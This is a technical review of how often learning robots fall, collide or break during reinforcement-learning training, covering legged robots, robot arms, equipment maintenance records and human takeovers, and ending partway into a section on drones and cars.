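
Daneshmand and colleagues gave CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, or one fall in 20 episodes. Both algorithms stayed well under the limit on HalfCheetah but exceeded it on the other two robots, Ant and Go1. On Ant, CPO ended training at 0.10 falls per episode and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.33. On Go1, PPO-Lagrangian ended at 0.38 and CPO at 0.96, so nearly every CPO episode still ended in a fall.

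The team argues that poor tuning does not explain this, but they used largely default settings for both algorithms and tuned neither, which weakens the argument. Each update used only 2,048 steps, about two full-length episodes. A policy that just met the limit would complete two episodes without a fall about 90% of the time, and a batch without falls gives the algorithm little information about how to avoid them. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 or 60 episodes, and their Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within the limit.

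Limiting warning signs did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the team assigned a cost of 1 to each step outside the safe region and limited the total cost to 5 per episode. On Ant, CPO met this limit but fell at least 11,119 times, compared with 838 when the limit applied to falls directly. A robot can fall so quickly that it spends only a few steps in the region meant to serve as a warning.

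### Safety filters during training

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out and, if the action is unsafe, changes it as little as possible to make it safe. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested one on a simulated Crazyflie, a small drone, that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. At each step, the filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion over the next 0.4 seconds. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts with one close to the proposed action, keeps the drone within its limits, and ends where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. The drone carries out the first action in the sequence, and the filter then repeats the search.

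The team combined the filter with two other changes. They reduced the reward by a penalty that grew with the size of each correction, and they started episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe sequence. PPO broke a limit in 82.8% of training steps without these three changes and in 0.22% with all three.

A violation in the 82.8% figure meant that the drone's position, speed, tilt or rate of rotation was outside a set range, not that it had crashed. The figure of eight extended slightly beyond the allowed positions, so even a drone that followed the path perfectly would break a limit. PPO also had no penalty for violations in that comparison. With the most effective penalty that the team tried, its share was still 67.0%, so the filter's advantage is real. CPO did not learn the task at all.

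The remaining 0.22% occurred because the team chose to let the filter exceed the limits, with a penalty for doing so, so that it would always find an answer. This made training more efficient but gave up the strict guarantee that is the main attraction of a filter.

Training with the filter reached a good score in 40% as many steps, but each step took five times as long to compute, so training in simulation took about twice as long. On a real drone that receives 50 commands per second, each step lasts 20 ms with or without the filter. The filtered version needed about 12 ms of computation per step, so a similar computer could finish each step in time, and training would be shorter because it takes fewer steps.

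The policy also came to depend on the filter. With a moderate penalty for corrections, it scored 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a penalty ten times as large, it averaged 211 without the filter, but the drone still broke its limits.

For flights on a real Crazyflie, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained new policies in a more realistic simulator, with random variations in the physics and noisy readings. With the same moderate penalty, violations rose to 6.3% of training steps, still below the 47.7% for PPO without a filter or a penalty. They flew only the finished policies on the real drone, so the study has no count of training failures on hardware.

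Filters do not always speed up learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that ATACOM, a safety layer that needs much less computation, slows learning by restricting exploration, especially at the start. This is compatible with the drone study, where starting episodes in safe states contributed a lot to the faster learning, because a safety layer does not provide such starts by itself.

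### What these simulators leave out

A simulated robot does not wear out, so Go1 starts each episode with undamaged legs, however often it has fallen. On a physical robot, loose screws and worn gears would change how it moves, and it might fall more often under a policy that had adapted to it when it was new.

Simulated sensors rarely fail, and Go1's policy receives the exact height and speed of its body, which a real robot has to estimate. The test for whether the robot has left the safe region also uses the exact height. Early in training, that region extends only 5 cm from the normal height, so an estimation error of a few centimetres could cause many needless takeovers or prevent necessary ones.

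Daneshmand and colleagues tested faulty movement by adding random noise to every command on HalfCheetah. They used a larger safe region than in their main experiments, and falls rose from 164 without noise to 388 with moderate noise and 1,659 with strong noise. A recovery controller that works well in a clean simulation may therefore protect a real robot much less.

Injuries are also missing, because none of these simulations includes a person. The closest equivalent is a collision with a gremlin, which adds 1 to the cost regardless of how hard the impact is.

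Repairs are the hardest of these to estimate from a fall count. If one fall in a hundred broke a part, Go1 would need about 175 repairs per run with PPO and about 8 with SafeExplorer. But the simulation provides no evidence for that rate over one in ten thousand. The rate could also differ between the two methods, since a robot that has learned to walk faster may hit the ground harder when it falls.

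## Legged robots: falls and manual resets

Trials on physical robots involve worn parts, noisy sensors and repairs that simulators leave out. Researchers usually report how quickly a legged robot learned to walk, but many do not report how often it fell or what broke. Some report the number of manual resets instead, which can differ from the number of falls. A person may have to carry a robot back from the edge of the floor even though it never fell, and a robot that can stand up by itself may fall dozens of times without anyone touching it.

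### Fewer manual resets on the Minitaur

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. It started with a random policy and no training in simulation. After about 400 attempts over two hours, it could walk at 0.32 m/s. Each attempt lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if the robot fell. A person had to reset the robot after a fall and whenever it ran out of floor. At 50 steps per second, the 160,000 training steps took about 53 minutes, so the robot was idle for more than half of the session.

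As precautions, the team set the motors to yield under load, smoothed the commands for the first 50 attempts, and penalised two common failures: rolling sideways and folding the front legs under the body. They mention frequent hardware and communication errors but give no count of falls, resets or broken parts.

Their figures do allow a rough estimate. The attempts averaged 400 steps out of a possible 500, so about 40,000 steps are missing. An attempt that ends early can lose at most 500 steps, so at least 80 attempts probably ended early. (The 400 attempts are a rounded figure, so the estimate could be well off.)

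Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* that the earlier trial needed over a hundred manual resets. They used the same type of robot and tried to remove the two main reasons for those resets.

To stay inside the training area, the robot learned to walk forward and backward as separate tasks, each with its own policy. Before each attempt, the software picked the direction that led towards the centre of the area. This worked even with a poor policy, because the robot usually began to move at least 1 cm in the right direction after 10 to 20 attempts. If the robot still got close to the edge, the attempt ended early. The value function then included the reward that the robot could have earned by walking on, because otherwise the algorithm would treat reaching the edge like a fall.

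To reduce falls, they limited how far the body may tilt:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_s\big] \ge 0, \qquad f_s = \min\big(15^\circ - |p|,\ 30^\circ - |r|\big)$$

Here $p$ is the pitch (tilt forwards or backwards) and $r$ is the roll (tilt to the side). A robot that pitches by 10 degrees and rolls by 12 has margins of 5 and 18 degrees, so $f_s$ is 5. If it pitches by 20 degrees, $f_s$ is −5. The algorithm adds $\lambda f_s$ to the reward and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training, much as PPO-Lagrangian does. The limit applies to an average, so the robot could still tilt too far and fall. When it fell, a hand-written routine took more than 12 seconds to stand it up again.

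On flat ground, in a 5-by-2-metre area, the robot learned to walk in both directions in about 1.5 hours. Two of the three runs needed no human intervention, and the third needed two manual resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets largely to the smaller training areas.

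The paper does not report how often the robot fell on hardware. In simulation, it fell about 40 times with the tilt limit and over 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes many training runs, which is impractical on a physical robot. If the robot fell as often on hardware as in simulation, a run with no manual resets could still have included about 40 falls.

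### Learning to walk in 20 minutes

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motors. The robot started from scratch, with about a minute of random actions, and learned to walk in about 20 minutes in each of four runs on foam tiles. It took similar times on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

In early experiments, the robot learned to dive onto its head. The reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, so when it tipped forwards, falling counted as moving forwards. The team fixed this by measuring speed along the ground. They also changed the robot's default joint angles, because the ones they had chosen in simulation led to more failures on hardware.

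The paper gives no count of falls, manual resets or damage. An attempt ended when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy from the team's earlier work then stood it up. People also lifted the robot and turned it around when it was about to leave the training area. Each 20-minute run on the foam tiles included about 17 minutes of data collection and one minute of software start-up. That leaves about two minutes for all resets and reorientations, so there were probably dozens at most.

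Falls may have been most frequent in the middle of training rather than at the start. On the foam tiles, the robot mostly shuffled at first and edged backwards. After five minutes it could inch forwards but was unstable, and after ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance. By 15 minutes, it had settled on a more cautious gait.

### A recovery controller on hardware

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a recovery controller on an A1 robot. It took over when the robot's body was below 20 cm or above 30 cm, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. On the physical robot, it kept control for one second each time.

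| Task | Starting policy | Training time | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with less energy | From scratch | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Walk with the feet close together | From scratch | 29 minutes | 0 |
| Balance on two legs | Trained in simulation | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 |

There were no manual resets in the two walking tasks. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 115 minutes, 13 more than these three tasks add up to.)

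By the rule of three, 45 minutes without a fall is consistent with an average of up to 3/0.75 = 4 falls per hour. The result is still impressive compared with the other methods, most of which could not complete ten attempts on hardware without a fall. But "from scratch" means something different here than in the trial by Smith and colleagues. The policy chose only the timing of the steps and, in one task, where to put the feet. A conventional controller turned those choices into motor commands, so the A1 could already walk when training began.

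The team also adjusted the takeover limits on the physical robot by running a random policy until they found limits that prevented falls. The count presumably excludes any falls during these tests.

The recovery controller's share of the steps shows how much each result depended on it. In the energy task, its share dropped from 20% to almost zero, so by the end the policy was keeping the robot upright mostly without help. In the balancing task, it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls there is mainly evidence of how well the controller worked. Recovery RL also had no falls in the first batch of the narrow-walking task, but its recovery controller was in charge for 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method. Using the controller that much slows learning because the robot rarely gets to use its own policy.

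### When a crash leaves no data

When a walking robot falls, the data recorded up to that moment is usually usable. After other failures, researchers may know only that the trial failed. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, faced this problem with Solo, a light four-legged robot learning to jump as high as possible. High jumps need a lot of current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut down and the robot crashes, leaving no usable measurement of height or current.

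A common fix is to make up a bad score for each crash, but someone has to guess how bad it should be. If the score is very bad, the algorithm may also avoid nearby settings that work. This matters for Solo because its best jumps came close to the limit at which the motors shut down.

Marco and colleagues instead use two statistical models, both of which make predictions for untried settings and state how uncertain they are. One predicts height and learns only from successful jumps. The other predicts the total peak current $g$ and learns from every jump, although nobody knows the shutdown limit $c$ in advance:

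- After a successful jump, the model receives the measured current and the information that $g \le c$.
- After a crash, it receives only the information that $g$ was above $c$.

The algorithm estimates $c$ along with everything else. The probability that a jump with settings $x$ succeeds is then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Phi\left(\frac{c - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted current, $\sigma(x)$ is its uncertainty and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the estimated limit is 112 amperes. Settings with a predicted current of 108, give or take 4, have an 84% chance of success, and settings with a predicted current of 116 have a 16% chance. To choose the next jump, the algorithm multiplies this probability by the expected improvement in height.

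The legged robot Solo made 50 jumps based on a planned motion with four adjustable control settings. At least ten crashed, all in one region of the settings. The best jump raised the robot's body to 78 cm, compared with 65 cm after manual tuning in earlier work. That jump drew about 104 amperes, and the algorithm put the limit at 112. The team does not report damage or manual resets.

This method uses information from crashes but does not prevent them. On three mathematical test problems, 69 to 79% of its trials succeeded, versus 50 to 70% with made-up scores. Marco and colleagues recommend it only where failures are undesirable but not catastrophic.

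### Newer trials on four-legged robots

*Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed recent count, from training a 12 kg robot called HoneyBadger from scratch. The study compared two ways of controlling the robot. In one, the policy sets a target position for each joint. In the other, a rhythm generator produces a trot on the spot and the policy adjusts where the feet go. Most runs used the CrossQ algorithm, and one used the older Soft Actor-Critic. The times below include a test after training.

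| Task | Method | Falls | Total time | Top forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, office | Soft Actor-Critic, joint targets | 43 | 40 min | 0.013 m/s |
| Forward, office | CrossQ, joint targets | 15 | 25 min | 0.85 m/s |
| Forward, office | CrossQ, rhythm generator | 38 | 30 min | 0.30 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint targets | 19 | 19 min | 0.25 m/s |
| Forward, cobblestones | CrossQ, rhythm generator | 39 | 17 min | 0.33 m/s |
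| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, joint targets | 6 | 25 min | Did not walk |
| Any direction, cobblestones | CrossQ, rhythm generator | 43 | 33 min | 0.25 m/s |

Across the seven runs, the robot fell 203 times in just over three hours, or about once per minute, and a person had to reset it after each fall. People also turned the robot around at the edge of the training area, but the paper does not count these interventions or mention any damage. Each row is a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

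The run with the fewest falls was also the least successful, because the robot learned only to stand. With the rhythm generator, the robot never fell in simulation but fell about 40 times per run on hardware. Bohlinger and colleagues explain that the generator often triggered a safety function that protects the joints near their limits, which caused many unnecessary falls. Protecting one part of a robot can therefore increase the number of falls, and a simulation may not reveal this.

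*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) reports the opposite result on a much heavier robot, the 60 kg Unitree B1. The robot learned to walk in five trials of almost an hour each without falling. It pulled a wheeled frame attached by slack ropes, which would have caught it but did not help it balance. A person turned it around near the edges of the room, and the paper gives no count of these turns.

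Their method changes the reward as the robot approaches its tilt limits. The weight on walking speed is $1 - \Delta$, and the weight on reducing tilt is $\Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \min\left(\left(\frac{\tilde{R}_{\text{roll}}}{\tau}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\tilde{R}_{\text{pitch}}}{\tau}\right)^2,\ 1\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and each $\tilde{R}$ is an estimate of the tilt that allows for exploration noise. If both tilts are at half their limit, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the two goals count equally. At the limit, speed no longer counts. Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, this method responds before the robot exceeds the limit.

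The changing weights are probably not the only reason the B1 stayed upright. Its policy adjusted a rhythmic gait that started from no movement, the sideways hip joints were fixed, and exploration altered the gait once per episode instead of adding noise to every command. In simulation, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees when it was rewarded only for speed. But a well-tuned fixed penalty and another adaptive method, CRPO, also kept it almost entirely within the limits. The new method's advantage over those two was speed, at 0.6 m/s compared with about 0.3 m/s. The hardware trials did not compare the methods.

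Five trials without a fall are also too few to show that falls are rare. If each complete run counts as one trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a fall in the next run is 45%.

### Humanoids

Two-legged robots fall more easily than four-legged ones, and someone has to catch them or pick them up. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot acts as a teacher and protects a humanoid while the humanoid learns on hardware. The system detects failures and resets the humanoid automatically. Larger humanoids are too heavy for the current setup.

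The newest fall counts for humanoids come from simulation. In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained two simulated commercial humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, from scratch. Each learned to walk in about 13 minutes of simulated time and fell about 440 times per run. The method makes the joints stiffer and also trains the algorithm on mirror images of some recorded steps, so it learns about both legs at once. Without these two changes, the G1 fell 1,942 times and the T1 fell 3,250 times.

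In runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk. This fits the usual expectation that failures cluster early, unlike the results for the simulated Go1 with SafeExplorer. Until it learned to walk, the robot fell about once every two seconds. If each manual reset took one minute, 13 minutes of movement would require more than seven hours of resets. Bohlinger and Peters plan to move to the physical robots next.

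### Comparing the trials

| Hardware trial | Robot | Ability at the start | Falls | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | None | Not reported | Over 100, according to Ha and colleagues |
| Ha and colleagues, flat ground | Minitaur | None, but a stand-up routine | Not reported | 0, 0 and 2 |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | None, but a stand-up policy | Not reported | Not reported |
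| Yang and colleagues | A1 | Could walk | 0, 0 and fewer than 5 | 0 in two tasks |
| Marco and colleagues | Solo | Planned jump | At least 10 in 50 jumps | Not reported |
| Bohlinger and colleagues | HoneyBadger | None, or a trot on the spot | 6 to 43 per run | One per fall, plus reorientations |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | B1 | Could stand | 0 in five runs | Reorientations not counted |

In the trials with no falls, the robot either could already walk at the start or explored through small changes to a smooth gait. The trials in which robots learned from scratch with noisier exploration either had many falls or did not report them. Prior walking ability and smoother exploration plausibly explain the difference, but the robots, tasks and definitions of a fall vary too much to say how much each factor contributed.

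None of the reports on these trials lists the damage caused by falls. *Berkeley Humanoid* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does so for a 16 kg humanoid, but its policies had finished learning in simulation. The robot fell 38 times on surfaces including concrete and unpaved roads, and after most falls it was ready to continue within five seconds. It had two hardware failures, which the team attributes to loose screws and glue.

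These 38 falls give some idea of how often a fall leads to a repair, but not of how often a robot falls while it learns. At the same rate, the roughly 440 falls of the simulated G1 would lead to about 23 repairs. Because the rate is based on only two failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 repairs to 78. The true number could lie outside that range, because the G1 weighs 35 kg and a robot that is still flailing may land differently from one that trips while walking.

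## Robot arms and hands: collisions, excess force and wear

A robot arm bolted to a table fails by pushing too hard, hitting things, dropping them or wearing out, and the wear can take months to show.

### How an exploring arm fails

Most industrial arms are stiff. The learner sends a position, and the motors push as hard as needed to reach it. Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, point out that this suits welding or spray-painting, where the arm touches nothing. When the arm touches something, its controller treats the contact as a disturbance and pushes against it. Suppose a policy commands a position 2 mm below a tabletop, and the arm and table together give way by 1 mm for every 100 N. The arm then presses down with 200 N. A policy that has not yet learned where the table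 is will often command such positions.

Robots also hit things with parts that have no role in the task. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes mishaps that occurred while an AI agent controlled robots by writing programs. One robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet while turning on the spot, and later overloaded a wrist by lifting a bucket from a squat. Another robot's elbow hit a camera when its arm was in an unusual posture. After each mishap, the agent added a rule to its later programs, such as checking every turn against the area that the base sweeps. These rules helped prevent repeats but not the first accident of each kind.

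Other failures involve the object. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a simulated arm to put a nut on a peg, and counted a violation when the arm dropped the nut, moved it out of reach or jammed it. Each of these would require a person to step in on a real robot. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) calls such events "intervention-requiring failures" and provides a set of simulated tasks for studying them. (A household arm can also break what it handles, which OOPSIEVERSE simulates as lost health.)

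Some teams count a violation when the arm leaves its permitted workspace. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode ends without an extra penalty if the arm's tip stays outside the limits for several steps in a row.

*SLAC* does some of this learning in simulation before the real arm moves, with a penalty for large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. The same penalty worked for all of its real-robot tasks.

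### Collisions with a stiff industrial arm

Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained a UR3e, a small industrial arm, to fit metal parts together. Their policy chooses a movement 20 times per second. It also chooses the settings of a force controller, which runs at up to 500 times per second and makes the arm yield on contact. One of the two force controllers they tried, *admittance control*, makes the arm behave like a mass on a damped spring:

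$$F_{\text{ext}} = m_d\,\ddot{x} + b_d\,\dot{x} + k_d\,x$$

Here $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the contact force, $x$ is how far the force pushes the arm back, and $m_d$, $b_d$ and $k_d$ are the chosen inertia, damping and stiffness. Once the arm is at rest, only the last term remains, so $x = F_{\text{ext}}/k_d$. A contact force of 20 N pushes the arm back by 10 mm at a stiffness of 2 N/mm, but by only 0.1 mm at 200 N/mm. In one task, the trained policy sharply reduced the stiffness when a peg first touched the surface, then raised it again to push the aligned peg into its hole.

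The other option, *parallel control*, combines a position controller with a force controller, and the policy decides how much weight each one gets.

The arm has a built-in emergency stop, but it ends the whole training session and a person has to restart the robot. The team therefore added three checks with tighter limits:

1. Can the joints put the gripper at the requested position at all?
2. Can they get there without exceeding a speed limit?
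3. Is the contact force below a limit?

If a command fails the first or second check, the arm ignores it and stays still for that step. If the force is too high, the third check ends the episode and the arm returns to its starting position. The team defines a collision as contact force above a limit, so the third check cuts collisions short but doesn't prevent them.

In simulation, the team tested whether a penalty for safety violations would reduce collisions. They trained eight versions of the policy, which differed in the force controller and in how many of its settings the policy could change. Each version had three training sessions of 50,000 steps with the penalty and three without. With or without the penalty, the reward also favoured low contact force. The average number of collisions per session was 386 without the penalty and 267 with it, a reduction of 31%. Across the eight versions,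 the reduction ranged from 1% to 53%. The paper divides the difference by the lower number instead of the higher one, so it lists reductions of up to 115%, which is impossible for a count.

The penalty may not account for all of the 31%. A collision ends the episode, so a robot that collides early starts more episodes in the same number of steps and gets more chances to collide. A session has room for only 333 full-length episodes, yet one version averaged 457 collisions without the penalty. The share of episodes that ended in a collision would have been a fairer measure. The penalty did not slow learning. One version reached a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and about 20,000 without it.

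The team then trained the best version of each force controller on the real arm, in two sessions per task. The table shows the average number of collisions per session.

| Force controller | Simulated peg, no penalty (50,000 steps) | Simulated peg, penalty (50,000 steps) | Real ring (20,000 steps) | Real peg (20,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 206 | 121 | 45 | 26 |
| Admittance | 462 | 300 | 34 | 4 |

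A hardware session contained about 17 minutes of movement, so 45 collisions amount to one every 22 seconds. The peg probably had fewer collisions than the ring because it went into a pulley with a slightly flexible centre, while the ring had to fit over a rigid bolt.

The parallel controller had far fewer collisions than the admittance controller in simulation but more on the real arm. With two hardware sessions per task and different parts, this is weak evidence that admittance control is safer, but it does suggest that simulated collision counts are a poor basis for choosing between controllers. The paper does not report whether any collision damaged the arm or the parts.

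### Taking over before the contact

A recovery policy can intervene before a force limit would. Shithil and Liu trained a Franka arm to plug in a USB connector, and counted an unsafe event when the arm pushed too hard or entered a forbidden area of the motherboard. Before each action, a neural network estimates the risk of a future unsafe event and how uncertain that estimate is, based on how well the training data support it. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is at least 0.65 or the uncertainty is at least 0.45.

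Each method below had three sessions of three hours on the real arm.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Unsafe events per hour | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy (SERL) | 56 | 19 | 71% |
| Recovery, standard risk estimate | 35 | 12 | 68% |
| Recovery, new network, risk only | 32 | 11 | 66% |
| Recovery, new network, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 5 | 83% |

All three recovery methods used the same recovery policy, so the drop from 32 to 15 comes from taking over when the estimate is uncertain. That drop is large compared with the standard deviation between sessions, which was 4 or 5 events.

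These counts exclude the preparation. The team set the two thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, and trained the recovery policy on 200 demonstrations that began close to failure. If the 50 failures happened on the real arm, they outnumber the 41 unsafe events that the full method avoided in one session, but are fewer than the 123 it avoided in three. The failures may also have done less harm than the unsafe events, because a person can stage failures gently. The benefit depends on how often the team reuses the thresholds and recovery policy, as with the recovery controllers for simulated walking robots.

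### Equipment records

Maintenance records are a better guide than collision counts to how quickly a machine wears out, because a motor may survive a thousand knocks and fail on the next. *ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) includes a maintenance record for two cheap robots designed for reinforcement learning: a three-fingered hand with nine motors and a four-legged robot with twelve. The record covers about 12 months at two sites.

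The first site logged about 9,000 training hours, bought 150 motors and broke 19. The second logged 5,000 hours, bought 40 motors and broke 10. Both sites therefore broke about two motors per 1,000 training hours (2.1 and 2.0), but the share of purchased motors that broke was twice as high at the second site (25% against 13%). Hours are the better denominator because unused spares count as purchased motors but don't wear out.

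The record has several limits:

- The figures are approximate and include the period when the robots were still under development. The team describes the finished version as much more reliable.
- They combine the hand with the four-legged robot, which put different loads on their motors.
- They give no failure rate for similar motors doing routine work, so they can't show how many failures exploration caused.
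- They count only motors. The usual maintenance problem was loose screws, which the team attributes to vibration from repeated impacts.

The close match between the sites is also partly luck. With so few failures, the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two.

The ROBEL software also counts how often joints come close to their position limits or exceed limits on speed and current. Two algorithms that had learned to turn an object with the hand still caused many such violations, which can wear out the robot.

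*Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (Chin, Majidi and Gupta, 2024) used a similar knob-turning task with three soft fingers, each driven by two motors. The researchers trained the robot in batches of about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 steps, at five seconds per step. The next batch was supposed to have 131,000 steps, but after 10,714 a finger failed at its hinge and pushed itself out of its housing. By then the robot had been active for 7.25 days.

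The repair was quick because the team had planned for this kind of failure. The base of each finger can rock backwards under a high force, and the soft parts are likely to fail before the expensive motors do. The housing fits together without screws, so a person could snap it back together after bolting on a new finger. This kind of failure wastes little more than the time before someone notices it.

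### Machines built to survive exploration

The feet of the Open Ant, a small walking robot, wore through during training. Lupu and colleagues covered them with rubbery "socks", which also improved the robot's grip. The wooden floor wore down too, and its dust changed the friction under the robot.

The Open Ant's joints cannot move far enough for its legs to hit each other, and its motors are large for its size. With two legs on the ground, a knee needs about 0.66 Nm of torque, and its motor can supply 0.82 Nm continuously. A cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54 Nm but has motors rated for 0.28 Nm. In an hour-long stress test with blocked joints, one of the weaker motors overheated and shut down after about 30 minutes. The stronger motors ran for the full hour, and heat sinks kept them below their temperature limit.

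Some hardware faults looked like software problems. Short communication dropouts kept interrupting long runs until the team traced them to a power plug, which probably lost contact when the robot vibrated, and replaced it with a direct connection.

The other machine moves a joystick to play Atari video games, which it watches through a camera. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, mounted all its moving parts on ball bearings to reduce wear, then fixed one failure after another:

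- Screws came loose, so they glued the threads.
- The motors' plastic gears wore out and a plastic connector broke, so they switched to metal ones.
- The joystick wore out, although people use the same model for years. The motors' default settings made the movements jerky, so the team chose smoother ones.
- With the new settings, a blocked motor drew more and more current until it needed a manual restart. The team added a "reflex" that stops the motor and cuts its torque for a millisecond whenever the current exceeds 1.2 amperes.

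After these changes, the machine ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. The published learning runs took about 145 hours and needed no human intervention.

The task is also gentle on the hardware, because the policy chooses among 18 preset joystick positions. A random action is no rougher than a deliberate one, and losing a game does no damage. The soft fingers had similar protection, because their policy chose among six preset sweeping motions. Exploration can do much more harm when the policy directly controls an arm's position and stiffness, as with the UR3e.

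The table compares the records. The last column gives the 95% range for the failure rate, assuming a constant rate.

| Machine | Training hours | What broke | Failures per 1,000 hours | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBEL, first site | 9,000 | 19 motors | 2.1 | 1.3–3.3 |
| ROBEL, second site | 5,000 | 10 motors | 2.0 | 1.0–3.7 |
| Soft fingers | 174 | 1 finger | 5.7 | 0.1–32 |
| Open Ant, published runs | 20 | 1 leg | 50 | 1–280 |
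| Physical Atari, published runs | 145 | Nothing | 0 | 0–21 |

The short records give only rough estimates of the true failure rates. The Open Ant's rate of 50 failures per 1,000 hours is based on one broken leg, which was missing a screw. Physical Atari's record of no failures is weak evidence that it breaks less often than ROBEL, because a machine that broke at ROBEL's rate would still have a 74% chance of running for 145 hours without a failure, and a 35% chance of running continuously for three weeks without one. By the rule of three, showing that Physical Atari breaks less often would take about 1,500 hours without a failure, or nine weeks on one machine.

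The better evidence for these designs is that some faults stopped after specific changes. For example, metal gears showed no wear after several weeks of use, whereas plastic ones had worn out.

### A person ready to take over

Many teams that train arms on hardware have a person watch and steer the arm when necessary. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of training steps in which a person steered the arm with a 3D mouse. With HIL-SERL, a widely used method of this type, that share averaged 54% over five tasks.

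That share is a poor measure of danger. With HIL-SERL, it was 39% for moving a ring and 77% for folding a towel, although a towel is unlikely to damage an arm. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, found a similar pattern on real robots when they kept a large pretrained policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust its actions. Their method's human intervention rate was 12% for plugging in a phone charger, 17% for hanging up a bag of snacks and 65% for laying a cloth over a frame. An earlier method needed more help on every task (23%, 62% and 85%), but the cloth again needed the most.

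People seem to intervene largely because the robot is making little progress. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with eight people who supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The robot was making less progress just before a takeover than at other times. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. The simulated arm couldn't break, so supervisors of a real arm may well take over more often to prevent damage.

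Software can provide much of this help. *UniIntervene* (2026) detects unproductive exploration and steers the arm back towards more promising positions. This cut human interventions by 57% compared with earlier methods. Its successor, UniIntervene++, switches control between the learning policy and two automatic helpers, one that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration and one that carries out a programmed plan for the task.

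With this system, a person controlled the arm for only 0.77% of training steps, or about 28 seconds per hour. The person and the automatic helpers together controlled it for 56% of steps, slightly more than the human share with HIL-SERL. The low human figure therefore mainly reflects how much human work the system saved, rather than how rarely the policy needed help.

The few remaining human takeovers may be more informative about safety. Lin and colleagues report that these takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states, while the helpers dealt with routine mistakes. This supports the expectation that dangerous behaviour happens mostly early on.

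Takeovers per hour would better show how closely someone has to watch, but they can't be calculated from a share of steps. Thirty-two minutes of human control per hour could mean 16 corrections of two minutes each or almost 400 of five seconds. Lin and colleagues do not report whether anything broke. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task, and at ROBEL's failure rate even the longest of these runs would have less than a 1% chance of breaking a motor. Teams would need to keep a shared record over many runs to detect breakage.

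The takeover counts would be more useful if the supervisor pressed one button to prevent damage and another to help with the task, and the team reported the two counts separately.

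## Drones and cars: crashes and driver takeovers

A moving vehicle can hit things over a wider area than an arm bolted to a table, which can hit only what is within its reach. The energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, as does Kahn and colleagues' collision cost. A 500 kg car carries about 1,900 joules at 10 km/h and 25 times as much at 50 km/h. A higher speed also leaves less time to prevent a crash. If a safety driver needs one second to react, the car travels 2.8 m in that time at 10 km/h and 13.9 m at 50 km/h.

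Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency response for many robots, but a drone that switches off its motors two metres above the floor hits it at $\sqrt{2gh} \approx 6.3$ m/s. Experiments with cars on roads can also endanger other people, who have not agreed to take part.

### 11,500 crashes on purpose

Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, deliberately crashed a drone to collect a large set of camera images taken just before collisions. Human pilots almost never supply such images, and most researchers try to keep a learning drone from crashing.

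They used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a cheap hobby drone with a protective hull around its rotors. The procedure was the same each time:

1. The drone took off and picked a random direction.
2. It flew straight until its accelerometer registered a collision.
3. It flew back to its starting point, using a camera to track its position, and picked another direction.

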